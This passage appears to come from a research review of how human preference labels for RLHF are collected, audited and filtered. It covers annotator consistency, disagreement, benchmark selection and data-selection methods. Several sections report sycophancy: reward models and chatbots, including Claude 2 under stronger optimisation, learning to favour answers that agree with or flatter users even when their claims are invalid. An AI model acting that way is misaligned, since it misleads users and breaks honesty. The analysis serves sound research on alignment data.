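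People's choices behind a veil of ignorance may not measure their moral preferences. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviewed surveys and laboratory experiments and concluded that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they express as a social planner deciding for others. This makes sense because someone behind a veil still has a stake in the outcome, so she may protect the worst-off to insure herself. A developer who wants moral preferences could ask people with no stake, although they may know less about the consequences.

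### Asking about oneself or about everyone

Changing the question is easier than building a game. A developer could ask "Which answer would you rather receive?" or "Which answer should the AI give to everyone who asks this?" The homeowner might choose the answer that opposes the property tax for the first question and the answer that helps the poorest for the second.

No published experiment seems to have compared these two questions on AI outputs. Datasets usually use one wording throughout. For example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 participants which answer they "would prefer to receive", a self-regarding question, and didn't ask anyone the other version.

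The nearest evidence again comes from self-driving cars. Bruno and colleagues describe a 2016 finding that people think a car in an unavoidable crash should protect the greatest number of people, but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. These answers are consistent because the first is about a rule for everyone and the second is about the respondent's own safety. If a dataset mixed them, the question each respondent was answering would be hidden context unless the developer recorded it.

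Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people also label the same item differently depending on whether they are describing it or judging whether it breaks a rule, such as a dress code. Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* reports that models trained on the descriptive labels found more violations than models trained on the judgments, apparently because people who see a forbidden feature don't always conclude that the rule was broken. By the same reasoning, a developer who asks annotators whether an answer contains medical advice shouldn't assume that those who say yes would want the AI system to withhold it.

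Even rewording a question without changing its meaning can affect people's answers. In a small survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 15 people rated pairs of items that differed only in wording. Ratings showed a statistically significant shift on one of the two pairs about harm, and two of the 15 participants shifted by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

Such shifts should be compared with a baseline, because people also change their choices when the wording stays the same. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". An experiment on wording should therefore show that a new question changes more choices than repeating the old one.

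### Knowing that an AI system will learn from the answer

People also choose differently when they know they are training an AI system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Rejecting one dollar out of ten therefore costs the second player a dollar but punishes the first for an unfair offer.

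People who knew that their responses would train an AI system rejected more unfair offers than a control group, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an announcement from the researchers' university, WashU. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants. In the first, those training the AI expected to play against it later, so they might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones from it. But WashU also reports that people training AI rejected more unfair offers even when they had nothing to gain, now or in the future.

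A follow-up, *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, made it more expensive to reject unfair offers. Participants trained an AI system to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make in a later session. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them the most money in both sessions, but they still rejected them.

These were decisions about small sums, not judgements of chatbot answers, but they suggest that an annotator who knows the purpose of her work may record how she thinks an AI system ought to behave rather than how she would choose for herself. In Coyne's terms, she may act as if she had authority even when the developer only wants evidence. Hired annotators normally know that they are producing training data, while a user who clicks on the better of two replies may not be thinking about it. Data from the two groups could therefore contain different mixtures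 of moral and self-regarding preferences, even if both groups answer the same question.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

InstructGPT's contractors had to infer what the user wanted, which assumes that annotators can take another person's perspective. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested this ability in people who do and don't claim welfare benefits.

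In the first study, 987 Americans chose between a public servant who would decide a claim in eight weeks and an AI program that would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5–30% more claims. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for themselves or from the other group's perspective. A second study tested 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, and paid participants for accurate predictions of the other group's answers.

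| Study | How much lower claimants' own ratings of the AI were | Non-claimants' predictions of claimants | Claimants' predictions of non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, representative sample | 5.9 points | 6.4 points too high | 4.8 points too low |
| UK, balanced sample | 5.7 points | 4.2 points too high | 0.9 points too low |

In the American study, imagining themselves as claimants did not help non-claimants, whose predictions were no closer to claimants' views than their own ratings were. In the UK, non-claimants closed about a quarter of the gap, while claimants closed most of it, and the claimants' remaining error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits did not predict detectably better. Payment may have helped in the UK, but that study also used a different benefit and different trade-offs, so the effect of payment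 can't be isolated.

A third study asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, and slightly less weight to accuracy. Their reluctance in the first two studies may therefore come mainly from caring less about quick decisions, and not so much from a special fear of errors. Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The UK study supports this well, but in the American studies claimants also clearly misjudged non-claimants. In the third study, they underestimated how important accuracy was to non-claimants by eight percentage points.

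The differences are modest on a 100-point scale, but pooling the answers would still favour the larger group. Claimants made up 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was about 4.7 points from the claimants' average and only 1.2 points from the non-claimants'. A developer who wants to know what claimants think should recruit claimants instead of asking other annotators to imagine being one. Claimants' answers need not be group-identifying, since a wrongful rejection would cost them their own money.

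### Training annotators to fit the algorithm

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues adapted people's choices to the assumptions built into the algorithm, whereas developers usually adapt the algorithm to people's choices. They tested the two assumptions that Knox had compared in earlier work: that people prefer behaviour that collects more reward, or that they prefer behaviour with less regret.

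Participants compared paths that a vehicle took across a grid. The researchers taught them the scoring rules first, such as one point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Control participants then compared paths in the ordinary way, and the others did so after one of these changes:

| Change | Participants (changed / control) | Movement towards the intended assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Display each path's collected reward | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
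| Display each path's regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Teach people to choose by collected reward | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Teach people to choose by regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Teach collected reward, then switch to a new game | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Teach regret, then switch to a new game | 10 / 10 | No meaningful difference |
| Ask which path has "better immediate outcomes" | 9 / 9 | Small, p < 0.05 |
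| Ask which path reflects "better decision-making" | 9 / 9 | Small, not significant |

Displaying the numbers worked even though the researchers never told participants to use them. The questions had weaker and less predictable effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to how well things turned out. The question instead moved choices significantly towards regret, which concerns the quality of the decisions. Groups of nine or ten people are too small to measure such effects precisely.

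Data that fitted the algorithm's assumption usually led to better learned rewards. But when people had learned to choose by collected reward and stayed in the same game, their choices fitted the assumption closely, yet the learned rewards worked comparatively poorly.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is plausible both in a game where the researchers supplied the goals and for the tutor's choice between a hint and the solution. An annotator may say that the solution leads to a better immediate outcome but the hint is the better decision, without changing her mind about what is good for the pupil. The more specific question clarifies her preference, as long as the developer records which question she answered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer because they contain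 different information. For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision.

The same techniques could create an artificial preference where there is no agreed score. If a developer displayed "fairness: 8 out of 10" beside one of the answers about property tax, many annotators would probably follow the number, and the developer would get its own opinion back as human feedback. Teaching annotators to apply a fairness formula carries the same risk. Influencing annotators in these ways is legitimate when they are extending the designers' judgement, but not when the developer presents the results as the public's values.

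Asking annotators again later wouldn't be enough to show whether they agree with their training. People who had learned to choose by collected reward kept doing so in a new game, which shows only that the training lasted. A better check would be to explain the training's purpose to annotators and ask whether they stand by the choices they made after it.

### Reflecting on one's own social position

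In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to examine their own viewpoint instead of teaching them one. Thirty online workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages, tagged them with the parts of their identity that had influenced their reading, and explained why. Five later gave interviews.

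The explanations contained information that a fixed demographic profile would miss. One black woman tagged her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty product. A man who had never experienced hiring discrimination said he could easily imagine how upset he would be if an employer accepted only women. Some people also reconsidered, including one worker who had called the job advertisement "very fair" but on reflection noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilinguals.

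It isn't clear how much of this came from reflecting on identity. The study had no control group, and a second careful reading alone might have revealed the language requirement. The researchers had written the advertisements to contain obvious fairness issues, and they raised gender and ethnicity before anyone gave a rating. This may have led some people to judge as members of a group who otherwise wouldn't have. A comparison group that rated the same texts without the identity questions would help separate the group preferences people already had from those the questions prompted.

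The tags were not always reliable either. One participant objected that people on low incomes couldn't afford the beauty product, but tagged the passage with her gender. Others wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a refusal to invest more effort or emotion. In the interviews, one person described painful childhood memories and another felt guilty about being privileged. Participants took 32 minutes on average and were paid £9 an hour, so each rated text cost about £2.40. A developer could afford that for only a small part of a large dataset, and would probably do best to choose questions where annotators disagree about values.

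## Audits of what preference datasets contain

In an audit, researchers re-examine judgements that developers have already collected, whereas experiments like these need new participants. They might look for annotators who contradict themselves, for example, or check whether the chosen answers flatter users more than the rejected ones. An audit can cover tens of thousands of choices from datasets that developers train on. But auditors can't ask the annotators further questions or change the situation to see how it affects their choices.

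### Answers without opinions

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether annotators' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. It draws on survey research that began with Philip Converse, who showed in 1964 that many people answered the same political question so differently on different occasions that they seemed to have no opinion about it. People without an opinion often answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

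Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no underlying opinion. A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording of the question. For example, people choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when they hear that 10% die. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, as when someone misunderstands the rating scale. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's actual values or tastes, though these may not be fully settled.

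A single label could belong to any of the four, so the proposed tests all involve asking more than once:

| Test | What the annotator judges | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item at a later time | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The same content in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | The same two answers in the opposite order | Hurried or careless work |
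| Cross-item | Different items that involve the same value | No coherent position, or an unsettled one |

Ghafouri and colleagues would train on genuine preferences and discard non-attitudes or give them less weight. The other two kinds call for better questions or a better task.

They applied the temporal test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs of ratings, the same person scored replies to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. This count overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because the prompts or replies differed in 71 of these pairs, and it is reasonable to rate different replies differently. In 44 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were all identical. One annotator saw the prompt "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100.

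The researchers classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received ratings of 87 and 54. An annotator could see the reply as either balanced or evasive.

These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers looked only at ratings that differed by at least 15 points. They also relied on their own view of what people could have a preference about. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would apply. But PRISM's participants rated replies during whole conversations, so some may have been reacting to what came before. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested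 values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. PRISM therefore offers little support for their claim that these problems are common in the judgements that matter most for alignment.

PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, provides evidence more relevant to values. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Annotators' two ratings were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the first reactor prompt, which mentioned ignoring alarms, averaged 15 points more than the second, so some annotators may have seen a real difference between the two reactor prompts.

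### What a consistency filter removes

A developer who wanted to keep only the more consistent annotators would need a way to measure consistency. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured it indirectly. For each annotator, they divided the variation in her ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation in random sets of her ratings. They treated a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 or above as a sign of weak or absent ones.

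The measure can't distinguish erratic annotators from those who make finer distinctions within a theme. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from a harmless question about school records to a request for a stranger's address. An annotator who rates all five at 90 has a ratio of zero. Another rates them 10, 10, 50, 90 and 90, and if random sets of her ratings vary just as much, her ratio is 1. The measure classes her as inconsistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully.

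Annotators with ratios below the median, the more consistent half, gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points if both halves rated equally many prompts, but the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2-point difference as the effect of filtering.

The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators that decided by majority vote whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these counts, there were about 150 prompts, and filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed about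 11% of the verdicts. Small panels also differ by chance, which may explain some of the changes.

Even with these corrections, the filter would mostly remove people who see less harm. An annotator's ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with her average harm rating. Age, education, ethnicity, politics and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio. A developer who compared the pool's demographics before and after filtering would therefore probably see no problem, even though the remaining judgements would favour a more restrictive chatbot.

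Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. But an annotator who considers every prompt about drugs harmful will have both a high average and a low ratio, so the correlation could also arise because strict annotators make fewer distinctions. Discarding permissive annotators on this evidence would settle a moral disagreement in favour of one side.

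Testing annotators with real repeats would avoid the problem with themes. But Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is "necessary but not sufficient" for validity. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass a repeat test, as will one who always picks the longer answer. On moral questions, a dogmatic annotator will probably pass more easily than one who sees merit in both answers. Consistency may not even be necessary, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, like the worker who noticed on reflection that a job advertisement excluded fluent bilinguals.

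Repeating items to check annotators' consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But so few repeats give only a rough measure of each person's consistency. If a developer repeats 16 comparisons and drops everyone who makes the same choice fewer than 12 times, only about 4% of people who click at random will get through, but the developer will also lose a fifth of the fairly reliable annotators who normally repeat their choice four times out of five. This is a reason to give inconsistent annotators less weight instead of removing them.

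### Why annotators disagree with each other

Disagreement between annotators may reflect different settled opinions rather than the indecision that can lead one annotator to contradict herself. *Diverging Preferences* examined disagreements in HelpSteer2, including the pairs that NVIDIA had removed for high disagreement, and in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs in which four annotators judged each pair. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

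The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. These were the main causes apart from refusals:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
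| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Annotators also disagreed about refusals, for instance when one answer refused to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet and the other listed some. Three researchers who coded the same pairs agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement (kappa just under 0.6). They inferred the causes from the texts, so the table doesn't record the reasons annotators would have given.

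Still, the table suggests that most disagreements in general-purpose datasets, such as whether a numbered list is better than a paragraph, have little to do with morality or group loyalty. Filtering by kind of preference would leave most of these pairs unchanged. It would mainly affect a smaller number, such as those about refusals, where the choice can matter much more to the people involved.

Reward models' scores tend not to reflect such disagreement. In one test, the researchers trained a model on HelpSteer2's average ratings, which run from 1 to 5. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 1.34 when each answer had annotators who strongly preferred it. It was 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called ties. Training a chatbot with such scores would push it towards one side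 of a dispute nearly as strongly as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They want developers to publish every annotator's labels instead of merging them, and to record dissent even when a system has to give a single answer, as courts publish dissenting opinions alongside a binding ruling.

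This argument is stronger for disputed values than for ratings of "Hello", where it is weak. Xu and colleagues accept that real differences of opinion are hard to tell from mistakes in practice. Individual labels would help, especially if some annotators judged the same pair twice, since repeated judgments can separate firm disagreement from indifference. A developer who keeps only the majority label can't make this check, and one who discards every evenly split pair treats disagreement and indifference alike.

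### Agreement with the user

Many researchers have suspected that reward models learn sycophancy because annotators like being told they are right. The best-known evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they labelled features of the replies in HH-RLHF and used a regression to show that people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

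That result alone doesn't show a taste for sycophancy, because some of those users may have been right. Researchers at Meta therefore had a language model grade both the agreeableness of each reply, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and the validity of the user's claim. They graded about 41,800 examples from three datasets. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points:

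| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or personal relations | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or personal relations | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The top-row difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is therefore due to the number of ties, not to a stronger preference for agreeable answers in HH-RLHF.

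The HH-RLHF result is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding but changes how to interpret it. People preferred answers that agreed with the user, but this preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. A preference for flattery fits the Chatbot Arena votes on moral claims better than it fits the other two datasets.

In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately with the user, and in 8.8% only the rejected answer did. But in 6.3% of pairs only the rejected answer challenged the user without good reason, compared with 2.2% for the preferred answer. Removing every pair in which the more agreeable answer won would therefore discard many examples of people rightly rejecting needless criticism from the reward model's training data. Reweighting pairs by whether the user's claim was valid makes more sense, and is close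 to what *From Preference Data to Personalization* recommends.

Meta's researchers suggest that the datasets may differ because their annotators had different roles. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users comparing chatbots, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves, and Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about diverse values. A user who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister has a personal stake in hearing "yes", while an annotator who only imagines being that user has less of a stake and may find it easier to say what she thinks is right. If so, Chatbot Arena would contain more self-regarding preferences, which would fit its large gap for invalid moral claims.

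The audit can't separate the effect of people's roles from other differences between the datasets. Moral or interpersonal claims appear in 30% of the examples in Community Alignment, 18% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so they may differ more from each other. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would have to show the same pairs to people in different roles.

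The grading adds further uncertainty. The AI grader matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items. But when three AI graders judged which of two answers was more agreeable, any two gave the same verdict only 54–61% of the time. All three still rated preferred answers as more agreeable overall in every dataset. The figures for particular kinds of claim come from one grader, so a gap as small as −2.3 could easily change sign with another. Community Alignment's annotators also do not always resist false claims. Among those in the United States, preferred answers to invalid factual claims were more agreeable by 10.1 points.

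### What reward models learn from the labels

A pattern in the labels may not carry over to the reward model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) checked this with two existing reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on three datasets, and one was also trained on a fourth, HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo recorded which of 19 features each text in HH-RLHF had. A reward model was meant to learn two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, but might learn the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, by accident.

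A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score when the other features stayed the same. Being harmless lowered the score by 0.85 points in the model that hadn't been trained on HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 in the model that had. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model therefore learned the data's main preference, for harmlessness, but still rewarded eloquence.

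The model's scores agreed with the annotator's choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57%. Revel and colleagues call the other 26% "alignment resistance". It consists of 18% that both models got wrong and 8% that only the model trained on HH-RLHF got wrong.

"Resistance" overstates what may be mostly ordinary error. InstructGPT's reward models also failed to predict more than a quarter of their own annotators' choices, and Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their crowdworkers. A model that reproduced every label in HH-RLHF would have memorised the dataset's mistakes. Many pairs also gave the model little to learn from. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two texts as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs, and when Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs, they often couldn't tell the texts apart either.

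GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. This could mean that many of the disputed labels were mistakes, or that the AI models shared a standard of helpfulness that differed from the annotators'. Revel and colleagues favour the second explanation, though they think noisy labels are partly responsible. If the second explanation is right, a developer who discards every label that an AI model disagrees with would be removing the annotators' actual preferences, not just their mistakes.

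A language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the annotators fell to 71%. When the rewriting made a preferred text less positive in tone, the odds of a new error rose by 13%. The effect is small, but it shows that the score depends partly on tone.

These audits don't show how a chatbot trained on the data would behave, because the last stage of training can strengthen or weaken what the reward model has learned. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Sharma and colleagues saw some sycophantic features increase when Anthropic's Claude 2 was optimised more strongly against a preference model. A gap of a few points in the labels could grow into a larger one in the chatbot's replies. Meta's researchers also warn that a model trained mostly on conversations in which the user is right may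 learn to agree in general, but they haven't shown that this happens with these datasets because they audited the labels without training on them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Recovering the criteria behind choices

Revel and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to look for, whereas *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries to discover the criteria from the choices themselves. In Constitutional AI, developers write principles and a language model applies them. In the inverse method, a language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that could explain the choices. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well those account for the recorded choices, and discards the ones that do badly. The goal is a list of at most n principles with which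 an AI annotator can reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

A developer could use such a list to notice that annotators were rewarding something unintended, such as confidence. But a short list tends to leave out rare concerns. A principle that affects only three pairs in 100 can improve the match by at most three percentage points, so the method may replace it with one about length, even if those three pairs are the only ones that contain slurs.

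A principle can also predict people's choices without being the reason for them. For example, "Choose the answer that opposes new taxes" reproduces the labels of the homeowner's three neighbours but doesn't explain why they chose them.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Movva, Milli and colleagues, has a similar aim. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as a way of learning interpretable descriptions of preference data. They object that such work assumes annotators have preferences to describe. If annotators with no opinion tend to click on the longer answer, researchers using an automatic method may conclude that people value detail.

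None of these audits labels choices as self-regarding, moral or group-identifying. Meta's category of moral and interpersonal claims describes what the user said, and the categories in *Diverging Preferences* describe how the two answers differ. Neither records why the annotator chose an answer. Asking a language model to guess the motives afterwards wouldn't help, because it would have only the same labels to work from. A developer who wants to audit motives has to collect evidence about them when annotators choose, for instance by asking a sample of annotators whether they would choose the same answer if they had nothing to gain from it.

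## Training experiments on filtering and reweighting data

An audit can show that a dataset contains careless choices or a preference for flattering responses, but researchers have to train models to learn whether removing such data helps. A controlled comparison trains the same model on different selections of data, with all other settings fixed, and tests the resulting models. Most of these tests use benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark affects which data look good.

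### What reward model benchmarks measure

A reward model benchmark is a set of answer pairs, each labeled with the better answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores that answer higher. The best-known benchmark, RewardBench, covers chat, safety and reasoning. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably do better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80%. They also note that most benchmark labels come from AI models or automatic procedures. One exception is PPE Preference, which contains people's actual choices.

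Benchmark makers filter their labels too. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged answers against written criteria, and the researchers dropped 15% of the samples because the annotators could not agree. The researchers argue that explicit criteria leave less room for cultural differences. That is reasonable, but a benchmark that leaves out contested pairs can't test how a reward model handles them.

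Liu and colleagues also trained the same reward model on each of 39 public datasets. Training on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes gave an average accuracy of 61.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4% for the dataset with the highest average. On PPE Preference, the Arena votes did better than that dataset, with 69.4% against 63.1%. They had an advantage there because the test consists of similar choices. Still, a developer who chose data by average accuracy would reject the dataset that best predicted what people chose.

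### Consistency with a trusted model

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million of them in two stages. The first stage involved people and produced about a million pairs:

1. The researchers started with a seed set of roughly 80,000 pairs. A language model rated how objective and how controversial each pair was and wrote a guideline for judging it. Annotators then checked labels against these guidelines. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. The pairs they verified became the "gold" data, and language models labelled further pairs as "silver" data.
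2. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
3. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar unverified pairs. They took eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident it was in the right one.
4. Several language models relabelled the retrieved pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples, and the researchers combined their verdicts.

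They ran this cycle eight times. The second stage involved no annotators. They trained a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone, then kept an unverified pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.

The best reward model trained only on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averages 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. On PPE Preference, the new model scores 77.3% and the earlier one 64.2%. A Llama model trained with the new reward model also did better on chat, averaging 40.9 on four benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for the same model trained with the better of two older Skywork reward models.

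To find out how much of this came from selection, the researchers trained reward models on differently treated versions of the same data:

| Training data | Average accuracy at the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Filtered by AI models alone | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0% | 83.0% |

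Adding 12 million unselected preference pairs did not improve on the seed model, but a model trained on about 290,000 selected pairs outperformed the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

Human guidance clearly mattered, but people's unaided choices contributed little. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their judgements raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, less than the difference of up to 0.6 points between the subsets of data used in this comparison. Adding written guidelines increased the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and AI assistants increased it to 3.2. The annotators helped most when they checked answers carefully against a standard. In Coyne's terms, they were extending the designers' judgement or supplying evidence about facts, and that kind of work raises scores on benchmarks that largely test correctness.

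Reversing a label goes further than deleting it, because it turns the annotator's judgement into evidence for the opposite view. Human judges agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed, so most reversals seem to correct mistakes. Liu and colleagues also put every pair that people had labelled into the first stage, so the automatic second stage mostly overrules other AI models. But the 92% average doesn't show whether the other 8% are scattered mistakes or concentrated on disputed questions. The researchers' controversiality ratings could help answer that.

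### Difficulty, or the reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used almost the opposite rule. They took a language model that had already been through preference training, along with its earlier version, and calculated how much that training had changed the probability of each answer:

reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

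The reward gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. If training made the chosen answer four times as likely and the rejected one twice as likely, the gap is β × log 2, or 0.69β, where β is a fixed constant. The researchers calculated the gap for every pair and trained a new model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

They reason that a pair with a large positive gap teaches the model little, since it already favours the chosen answer. But they rank gaps by signed value, so pairs in which the selecting model favours the *rejected* answer come first. Their argument depends on such pairs being rare in good data, which they may not be. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of five open datasets. If the selecting model also disagrees with roughly 20–30%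 of labels, the "most difficult" 10% consists entirely of pairs that Skywork's filter would remove or reverse.

The selected pairs were nevertheless useful. These are the accuracies on RewardBench of reward models trained on each dataset:

| Dataset | Selected 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork (an earlier, smaller set) | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
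| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected pairs beat a random sample every time, but the full dataset was best in three of the four cases. On the Skywork data, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. Qi and colleagues write that their method surpassed the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, yet it was ahead in only 11 of the 20 reward model scores they report. The method did better when they used the selected pairs to train chatbots directly, winning seven of eight comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

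Opposite filters can both raise scores because they are applied to different data. In a huge collection of public datasets, a label that contradicts a good reward model is often wrong, but in a smaller, already cleaned set, a pair with such a label may be the most useful for training. A developer therefore can't tell from the disagreement alone whether to discard a pair or train on it first.

### What a filter removes

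Djuhera and colleagues trained eight language models on each of the five datasets with identical settings and tested the resulting chatbots on 14 benchmarks. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average score was 50.1 before preference training. It rose to 54.0 with TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets, but only to 50.4 with HelpSteer.

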